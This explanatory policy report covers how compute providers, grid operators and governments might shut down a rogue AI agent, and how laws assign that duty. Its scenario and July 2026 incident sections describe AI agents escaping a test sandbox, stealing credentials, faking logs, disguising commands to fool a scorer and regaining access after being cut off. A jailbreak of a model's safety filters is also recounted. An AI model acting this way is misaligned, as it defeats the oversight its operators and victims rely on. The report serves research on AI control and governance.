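Compute providers have a role in three of these steps. A cloud firm can act at step 2 on its own initiative, by revoking keys or blocking one machine. A data centre operator can take only step 4, which is much less targeted. A colocation operator might receive an order at step 5 to unplug a tenant's network line.

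Colgan and colleagues do not think the five steps that come before anyone intervenes in the grid would fail independently. If they did, and each failed half the time, all five would fail together only about 3% of the time. But the developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the agent may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may argue too long about whether they have lost control. A capable agent could cause any of these problems by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, and all of them together would be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

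An agent or an ordinary criminal could also abuse the stop order. Perez argues that whoever receives a stop order must authenticate it and check the sender's authority, because a system that obeys any plausible request is as easy to hijack as to stop. The equipment that carries out the order should also work independently of the agent. A cloud company can meet that condition by running its network controls on machines that no customer can reach, but a small firm can't meet it if its agent holds the administrator password.

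### A licensed model on leased racks

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a moderately dangerous system, because in a civilisational emergency officials might disregard the legal obstacles. In their scenario, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm for private use and gives it the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. The firm trains the model further for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the altered model or the machines, so step 3 fails. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers to shut down dangerous systems, but this developer has no way to shut down the firm's model.

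Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of the credentials to revoke at step 2. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the victims can respond. It also feeds the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing. A know-your-customer check would not have helped, because the customer is a real company that pays its bills.

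That leaves the data centre operator, which can cut the power to the firm's racks. This would stop the agent if the model runs nowhere else. But the operator would have to act against a paying tenant whose records look clean, based on complaints from strangers. If it refuses, Colgan and colleagues see a court order as the realistic way to force a shutdown.

The data centre operator matters so much in this scenario because the customer holds the weights under its licence. If the customer had instead used the model over the internet, as the software firm in the running example probably does, the developer could have stopped answering its requests.

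### Why cutting the electricity is a weak backstop

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Because running an agent takes less computing power than training it, the sites that could host one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

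Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. Grid rules do not provide for the urgent disconnection of an industrial site, and their drafters did not imagine that a computing facility might harm people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the system could have copied itself elsewhere.

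Even a lawful order might achieve little, because backup power can keep data centres running after they lose their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened, and Virginia has had at least three. In July 2024 about 70 data centres switched to their own supplies after a high-voltage line failed, and in February 2025 about 40 did the same after another line malfunctioned, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026), which Christie reproduces at length in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) put the number in the first event at 60. In the third and longest event, a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

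Nobody was trying to shut these data centres down, and in the two line failures they disconnected themselves to protect their equipment. An official who wanted to stop an agent could also demand that the operator turn off the data centre's generators. But an operator willing to do that would probably also be willing to switch off the servers, which would make involving the grid unnecessary.

Disconnecting a very large site could damage power plants if the grid operator doesn't reduce supply as quickly as demand drops. The two line failures each removed less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, which the regional operator, PJM, could handle. One of its senior managers asked what would happen if the drop were 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts.

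Other data centres will barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk analysis firm Occam Edge is tracking 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply. The US government also relies on generators to keep data centres running. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to use backup generators so that households had more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026).

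### When a provider's cut-off works

A cloud company that blocks a customer's machine avoids most of these problems. It needs no court order, and the block works whatever the source of the electricity. But the company still has to act before the agent moves. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere before people detect it and order a shutdown. The same applies to any cut-off, which succeeds only if

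*time to detect + time to locate + time to decide + time to carry out < time the agent needs to set up elsewhere.*

A provider has the best chance of stopping a dangerous AI system when a victim complains promptly, the records lead to one account, and the provider will act without waiting for a judge. OpenAI's 35-second switch shortens only the last of the four delays.

The agent's side of the inequality depends largely on who holds the weights. An agent that uses a developer's model over the internet cannot copy the model unless it steals the weights. It could still move its own program to another server and keep sending requests, so the cloud company should tell the developer which customer account the agent is using. An agent with its weights on the same machine needs only a second machine powerful enough to run them and time to transfer the files.

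If copies of the system are already running with other providers, each provider must find and stop the copies it hosts, and the first cut-off may alert the remaining copies. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question what level of proliferation would make an "off switch" infeasible.

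Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are a harder case. A provider can stop the copy on its own servers, but the customer can restart the model from the same files on another company's servers or on privately owned hardware. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, most cybersecurity professionals believe the only answer to such models is to use AI against rogue AI.

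Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point goes further, telling ITPro that AI is on phones, laptops and networks and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." That would be true of turning off all AI, but in most emergencies people would need to find only the copies of one agent. An agent that depends on a large model also needs powerful machines that somebody owns or rents out. Even so, Colgan and colleagues note that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device.

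A US court may have no power over a data centre abroad, but a multinational cloud company can cut off access to its own machines there without a court order. If the agent has rented servers from a foreign company that ignores complaints, neither the court nor the cloud company can do much.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July 2026 attack shows how these delays add up. A technical report from OpenAI gives the main dates, which begin before the attack.

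| Date (2026) | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert reveals agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads to an internal software store that agents have taken over | OpenAI takes the store offline and revokes the agents' credentials, then resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet | None |
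| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects and contains the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | The companies connect their investigations, and OpenAI blocks the test |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI traces the remaining uses of the models | It shuts down the main model and its relatives, the last on 29 July |

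Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI as the work of an autonomous agent of unknown origin, according to Adversa AI's *The AI agent sandbox escape that breached Hugging Face* (2026). Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the agents gained administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. The attack lasted four and a half days, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

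OpenAI took much longer to stop the source. It blocked the test twelve days after the agents first reached the internet. Yet the conditions for a cut-off were close to ideal, because the models ran in OpenAI's own research environment and OpenAI was willing to stop them once it understood what they had done. The delay came first from the decision in June to let the test continue, and then from the time it took to detect and attribute the attack. Even after 20 July, OpenAI needed nine days to find and shut down a little-used version of the main model.

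The compute provider Modal was used in the attack but had no part in stopping it. Modal runs customers' code on its servers, and one customer had published an application there that let anyone on the internet run code. An agent used that application to attack Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) about the customer's security gap, and said in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way". OpenAI's account of the response does not mention Modal or any other compute provider cutting off a customer.

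If Modal had noticed the traffic and isolated the customer's application, the agents would have lost one place to launch attacks from. The models would have kept running at OpenAI, and the agents had other ways to reach the internet. Modal would also have cut off a customer who was careless but had no part in planning the attack. An investigator following the traffic back from Hugging Face would have reached Modal and its customer first, and would have needed their records to trace it any further toward OpenAI.

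OpenAI's own cloud provider might not have noticed anything either. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to open internet connections in OpenAI's public cloud account. This could have looked to the provider like OpenAI changing its own settings.

Two other details make the scenario of Colgan and colleagues more plausible. AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that outside investigators found agents disguising their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed, although the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not their human supervisors. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed that material.

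The incident is weaker evidence about an AI system that is trying to survive. The agents were looking for test answers, and some ended their own runs to gather information for the group. An agent trying to survive a cut-off would have had more reason to copy itself elsewhere beforehand.

### What remains if providers fail

The last resorts are far more destructive. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a Vox article reposted by QOSHE, describes an analysis by the research organisation RAND of three possible responses to a catastrophic loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* attributes the analysis to Vermeer (2025) and lists the options as "tool AI", an internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.

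Defenders could use tool AI, meaning more limited AI systems, against the rogue one. This would spare the infrastructure that people depend on, but the tools would have to be capable enough to win, and they would have to remain under control themselves. A global internet shutdown would separate copies of the system from one another and from their victims, but each copy would keep running on its own machine. Defenders would also lose their usual means of working together. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground could disable electronics over a vast area, including those that hospitals and power stations need.

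*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) focuses on chips. In one of its plans, governments do little until AI has caused substantial harm, then deal with the emergency and set up worldwide monitoring of computing power. Its emergency appendix covers tracking down rogue AI systems, limiting their spread and, as a last resort, a shutdown. A shutdown could be anything from straightforward to effectively impossible.

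Their ratings of the technology suggest why the range is so wide. They see no technical hurdle to tracking chip shipments or to restricting chips at data centres, for example with kill switches. They rate tracking chips through the hardware and monitoring or restricting consumer computers lowest. The best-developed tools are therefore suited to stopping a system that runs in a few large data centres, and governments would struggle most with one that had already spread to small machines.

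Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* covers a wider range of measures and sorts them by severity and by whether the AI is resisting. The framework is meant for catastrophic incidents, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

| Class | Adversarial: an AI works against human control | Accidental: control fails through the way systems interact |
|---|---|---|
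| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI used against AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing infrastructure, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on compute |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic collateral damage | Shutdowns in several countries, severing of cross-border infrastructure |

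Isolating one customer belongs in Class 0. Class 2 goes well beyond the last step that Colgan and colleagues consider, which is disconnecting a particular data centre rather than a society's power supply.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. A provider could agree with customers beforehand which readings will pause a job. An adversarial system, however, can adapt to each measure, so officials would escalate deliberately and keep the restrictions in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. If they lifted the restrictions too early, a dormant copy on an overlooked device could start again.

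A provider may not know which column of the table applies. At first, an agent that keeps restarting because the customer set up automatic replacements looks much like one resisting shutdown. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework, but providers would need both to choose the right response or restore a customer's account.

### What a partial cut-off buys

A provider that cannot stop every copy of a dangerous AI system may still help by stopping the copies it hosts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that switching off the original system may help even when it does not end the wider process. The benefit is clearest when an agent is spreading.

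Suppose the number of copies of an AI agent doubles every day, and a provider removes 90% of them. The remaining tenth would take about 3.3 days to return to the original number, because log₂(10) ≈ 3.3. Removing half the copies would delay the agent by one day, and removing 99% would delay it by about 6.6. In general, removing a share *s* causes a delay equal to the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1/(1 − *s*)). Real agents would not spread so regularly, and new copies might be harder to place once other providers were on guard. But in this simple model, one large provider can gain days without finding every copy, though the delay is small if the agent can double its numbers every few minutes.

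If investigators leave a known copy running, they can watch where it connects and might find the others, whereas a sudden block may warn an adversarial agent. The case for waiting is strongest when the known copy is doing little harm. If it is breaking into hospital networks, the provider could instead isolate it and search its saved memory for the addresses of other copies.

The days gained are valuable because potential victims can use them to protect themselves without knowing where the agent is. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which made the old ones useless to any agent on any provider's machines.

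## What do laws and bills require of compute providers?

A cloud company can deal quickly with a complaint about a customer's agent only if it already has the customer's details, a tested way to stop the machines, and staff who know how to use it. Many cloud companies have these things for commercial reasons. The clearest attempt to require them by law was a 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed.

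### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would mainly have regulated the developers of very large AI models. One short section would have put duties on anyone who "operates a computing cluster". The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

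The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that can be used to train AI, are linked by data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that capacity takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100s if their speed is measured on 16-bit numbers, or about 50,000 if it is measured on 8-bit numbers, which they process roughly twice as fast. The bill did not specify a number format, so an operator with 60,000 H100s could have disputed an attorney general's claim that it had a cluster.

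The figures came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required owners of clusters this large to report them to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order counted only machines in a single data centre. SB 1047 dropped that condition, so several linked buildings might have counted as one cluster.

The operator of a computing cluster had these duties only when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". In most cases, that meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. The bill set no period for counting a customer's use. Even a modest customer reaches 10^26 operations eventually, so an operator would presumably have had to judge from the size and length of the contract whether the duties applied.

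SB 1047's two thresholds could have covered a developer but not its compute provider. In Heim and Egan's example of a 60-day training run, the developer uses 48,000 H100s. The bill would have covered that developer in full. But on the 16-bit rating, those chips have less than half the capacity of a "computing cluster", so a provider with nothing larger would have had no duties under the bill.

For each large customer, the operator needed written procedures to collect the customer's identity, business purpose, email address, phone number and source of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It then had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. If the customer returned for another large job, the operator had to validate the details and repeat the assessment. The bill did not clearly require the operator to validate the details for the first job,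 when a shell company would be hardest to recognise.

Operators also had to log the IP addresses customers used to access or administer the machines, with dates and times. They had to keep records of their compliance for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. To limit the intrusion, an operator could let a corporate customer supply company contact details instead of a named employee's.

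The last duty was to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a customer's resources. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), in June 2024 this covered only resources used to train a covered model. By August the legislature had extended it to resources used "to train or operate models under the customer's control". This was a large change because an agent that attacks other companies normally uses a finished model, and an operator that could interrupt only training could not stop it.

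The bill did not define "promptly" or specify when operators should use the switch. It would have required them to be able to cut off a customer, but not to actually do so. The California Legislature gave developers much more detailed instructions.

| | Developer of a covered model | Operator of a computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | For training and for all covered models it controls | For resources on which a large customer trains or operates models |
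| Written conditions for a shutdown | Yes, in its safety protocol | No |
| Duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million for related violations |

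The penalties for operators were small compared with what they earn from large customers. At $350 million, Heim and Egan's 60-day run would cost roughly $243,000 an hour, so a first fine of $50,000 would have equalled about twelve minutes of that customer's rent. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction or damages in court, which might have worried an operator more.

The operator section covered only computing done for customers, so it would not have applied to a company that trained models on its own chips. That company would have needed a shutdown capability as a developer. Google would have had one duty as the developer of Google DeepMind's models and another as the operator of the cloud that Anthropic uses. This division avoids much of the problem of in-house computing.

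Colocation was a bigger gap. The bill did not define "operates", so it probably would not have covered a data centre whose tenants run their own servers, even though in Colgan and colleagues' scenario the data centre has to cut them off.

### What became of the operator duties

Most of the public argument over SB 1047 was about developers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sided with the sponsors and called the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

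In July 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to delete the customer checks from the operator section of SB 1047, arguing that they duplicated federal requirements and had little to do with developers' safety. The bill's list of customer details does closely follow a 2021 presidential order on foreign users of American cloud services. But the federal rule under that order was still only a proposal, and it concerned foreign customers, whereas SB 1047 called for checks on large customers of any nationality.

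The legislature kept the customer checks but dropped the June version's requirements that operators publish a uniform price schedule and not discriminate unlawfully between customers. Those requirements might have limited the favours cloud companies do for developers they own shares in, but had no obvious use in an emergency.

A more basic weakness is that operators would have had to judge a customer's intentions without seeing its code or data, so a dishonest developer could have claimed its training run was climate modelling.

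In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost, although smaller models might be just as dangerous. This objection is serious for the operator duties in particular, because the bill would not have required the software firm's cloud company to know who the firm was or to be able to stop its agent.

In 2025 California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It kept the 10^26 threshold for models and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It dropped the duties on cluster operators and the requirement that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown. Large developers must instead publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

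### The federal rule on foreign customers

The federal proposal that Anthropic had in mind began with an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, launch an attack and then disappear. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to implement it.

The rule would bind American companies that sell infrastructure as a service, meaning basic computing resources on which customers run software they choose. Each company would need a written programme to find out which customers are foreign, verify who they are and identify their beneficial owners. It would have to certify this programme to the department every year and make sure that its foreign resellers ran the same checks. A company could get an exemption from the identity checks if it ran a good enough programme to deter abuse. The rule has no size threshold,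 so the checks would cover even a foreigner who rented a single server.

The proposal would also require a cloud company to tell the department when it knows of a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of assisting malicious hacking. Biden had asked for this requirement in his 2023 order.

The rule comes closest to a cut-off in its "special measures". The department could forbid or restrict accounts held by a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious hacking, or accounts across a foreign jurisdiction where many such people operate. The idea comes from banking, where the US Treasury can order American banks to restrict or close the accounts of suspect foreign banks.

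Officials would first have to investigate, consult other departments and consider the effect on legitimate business. This process might work against a known hacking group that keeps opening new accounts, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that began attacking hospitals this morning. It also would not apply to American customers. Neither the software firm nor OpenAI would have faced a special measure.

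By mid-2025 the department had not issued a final rule, so the proposed requirements were not binding. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order also removed the original basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still finalize the rules on identity checks and special measures without new legislation.

### Remote access to chips

Export controls restrict where companies may ship advanced chips, but they apply less clearly when a customer in another country uses the chips over the internet. In May 2025 the Department of Commerce warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer based in China was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that knows nothing about its customer's plans faces much less legal risk under that warning.

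The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it already controls their export. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed another in January 2026.

By November 2026 attention had turned to chip sales. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a bipartisan push to put stricter export controls into the annual defence bill after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also thought Congress might restrict chip exports before the session ended. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

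A remote-access law would give cloud companies a strong reason to learn who their customers are and to turn some away. But it would concern the customer's nationality and purpose, and would not require the company to be able to stop an approved customer whose system had become dangerous.

### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are broader proposals on advanced AI. All three were before Congress at the start of December 2026, and none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The duties it describes fall on the companies that develop AI.

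The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines three sizes of "frontier developer" and the independent organisations that would assess them, but it does not define a cloud company, a data centre or a computing cluster.

A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Developers in either category must also have trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. Google and Meta would therefore qualify because of the models they train, but a company that only rents out chips would not, whatever its size.

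A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two original leaders, lists three sets of rules that the regulator would have to write within 180 days, covering developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of independent assessors, and which changes to a model or framework would require fresh scrutiny. None of them is about compute providers. The regulator could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the U.S. House of Representatives text does not authorize it to lower them.

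Even so, the FRONTIER Act would affect providers through their contracts. A large developer would have to explain in its framework how it protects model weights from theft and how it responds to incidents, including loss of control. If the weights are on rented machines, the developer needs the provider's help with both, so the contract would probably require the provider to meet security standards, give access to logs and name an emergency contact. These terms could help when the developer wants a system stopped, but the developer would have no reason to let the provider stop it against the developer's wishes.

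Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The July version would have overridden some state laws. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

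The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports and greater openness from frontier labs, and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months.

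One provision of the SAFE AI Act could eventually involve compute providers, though the limits it allows would bind developers. The regulator could make developers limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to developing them. Computing power is the easiest input to count. If a developer agreed to a cap on chip-hours, its cloud company's bills would be an obvious way to check compliance, much as Heim and colleagues proposed that providers act as verifiers.

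The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Such a licensing system could easily bar cloud companies from hosting unapproved models, but Hashim and colleagues mention no such rule, and no duty on compute providers in any of the three proposals. Their comparison is short, so it may have left out a minor clause on providers in MONITOR or SAFE. The definitions are stronger evidence about FRONTIER. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also place its shutdown duties on AI companies.

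The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an earlier bipartisan bill led by Mitt Romney, would have regulated compute providers as a group in their own right. It defined both a "covered data center" and an "infrastructure-as-a-service provider". Its data-centre threshold was the familiar 10^20 operations per second, although it kept the condition that the machines be in one place. The bill would have created an AI safety office in the Department of Commerce, and it had a section on overseeing models, chips and cloud services.

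Romney and three of the other sponsors had published an outline in April 2024 proposing that companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI hardware should vet their customers and report heavy use. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote.

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill, which gives them a chance to add compute providers. The July attack on Hugging Face, which several sponsors cite, gives them less reason to do so, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test.

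### State laws after SB 53

Other states have followed California's narrower law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois law, SB 315, adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie. Connecticut has a narrower law about internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. All of these laws place their main duties on developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that many of the state provisions reappear in the draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, which helps explain why the federal bill has the same gap.

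These laws could still help a provider indirectly. A cloud company may learn from a large customer's published safety framework how that customer plans to handle an emergency. The state may also receive an incident report before the provider notices anything, but SB 53 does not require the state to share the report with the provider.

Tam advises businesses that use advanced models to review their contracts with developers, limit what AI systems may do, and set up ways to suspend autonomous functions. The software firm could follow this advice by giving its agent a password the firm can cancel. Its cloud company could make such a precaution a condition of service, but no state frontier law requires it to.

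### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act places many duties on "providers", meaning companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name. A company that only rents out chips is not a provider in this sense. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

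The mention of physical infrastructure affects cloud companies indirectly, because a developer cannot secure a building it does not own and has to rely on the owner's promises. A separate EU cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, directly requires cloud companies and data centres to manage risks to their own networks and report significant incidents. Its purpose is to keep their services secure and running, and it does not require them to be able to cut off a customer whose AI system endangers someone else.

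China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also use "provider" to mean the company that offers an AI service to the public. If that company finds a user breaking the law with the service, it must take steps such as warning the user, restricting functions or ending their service, and it must keep records and report the matter. A company that supplies only the servers has no such duty under these rules.

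Since December 2022, China's Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law has required companies that rent out servers or sell cloud services to obtain customers' real identities. Internet companies must also recheck any account they flag as suspicious, and restrict or suspend it where the rules require that. The law has no computing threshold, so it covers a tenant as small as the software firm. Although it targets fraud, it comes closest of the measures in force discussed here to what a cloud company would need in the running example.

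### More demanding model laws

Some advocacy groups have proposed licensing compute providers. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI proposes separate licences for training advanced models, for applying them, and for running large data centres or cloud services. To keep its licence, a compute provider would have to check its customers' identities and track how they used its hardware.

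The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024 and a revision, the Responsible AI Act, in 2025. The 2024 draft would have created a federal agency to license the most capable AI systems. Anyone who bought, sold or moved even one high-end AI chip would have had to report it, so the agency could have known before an emergency where the chips were.

A licence gives a regulator much more power over a provider than SB 1047's fines would have. A cloud company can absorb a $50,000 penalty, but losing the right to run its largest data centres would threaten the whole business. But the regulator would have to be willing to use that power, and closing a data centre over a paperwork failure would hurt every customer who uses it. Fines that rise with the customer's bill would be a smaller threat, but might be a more credible one.

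Licensing would also need inspectors who understand data centres, and it would push some customers toward countries that don't require a licence. Neither proposal has become law. The table leaves out rules that apply to all businesses, such as sanctions.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What is required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Operators of clusters of at least 10^20 operations per second; developers | Operators: identify large customers, keep records, be able to shut their resources down | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
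| SB 53, California | Developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Developers | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Enacted |
| Customer identification rule, US | Cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Verify foreign customers; restrict accounts under "special measures" | Proposed January 2024; not final by mid-2025 |
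| Remote Access Security Act, US | Cloud companies, through export controls | Obey controls on remote use of chips | Passed the House, January 2026 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, US | Developers, with oversight of chips and cloud services | Federal reporting and review | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, US | Developers; assessors | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Introduced July 2026; revision outlined in November |
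| MONITOR Act, US | Developers | Approval before release | Introduced December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act, US | Developers | Government testing, safety standards, possible limits on inputs | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| AI Act, EU | Developers and deployers | For the largest models: risk assessment, incident reports, security of infrastructure | Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
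| Generative AI measures, China | Companies that offer AI services to the public | Act against users who break the law, and report them | In force since August 2023 |
| Anti-fraud law, China | Internet companies, including cloud and server firms | Obtain real identities; recheck and restrict suspicious accounts | In force since December 2022 |
| *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI | Large data centres and cloud services; developers | Licence, identity checks, tracking of hardware use | Proposal |
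| Center for AI Policy model bill | Developers; anyone who trades or moves high-end AI chips | Licences for the most capable systems; chip reports (2024 draft) | Proposal, revised 2025 |

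## Can a government order a cut-off?

The US government has already made a company withdraw an AI model that the public was using. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both for everyone that evening. The order went to the developer, not to the companies whose machines ran the models. It relied on export law, which Congress did not write for AI emergencies. Bills in the United States and the United Kingdom would give officials a power designed for such emergencies.

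### The June 2026 directive

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which anyone could use, had filters to block help with hacking. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon found a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak", and used it to make Fable point out flaws in software.

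Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also raised the alarm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

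| Date (2026, Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrives |
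| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable worldwide |

A source at Anthropic told Axios about the 1 pm deadline. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the 90-minute deadline came with the letter instead. In Axios' more detailed account, Anthropic let the first deadline pass and obeyed the written order in under five hours.

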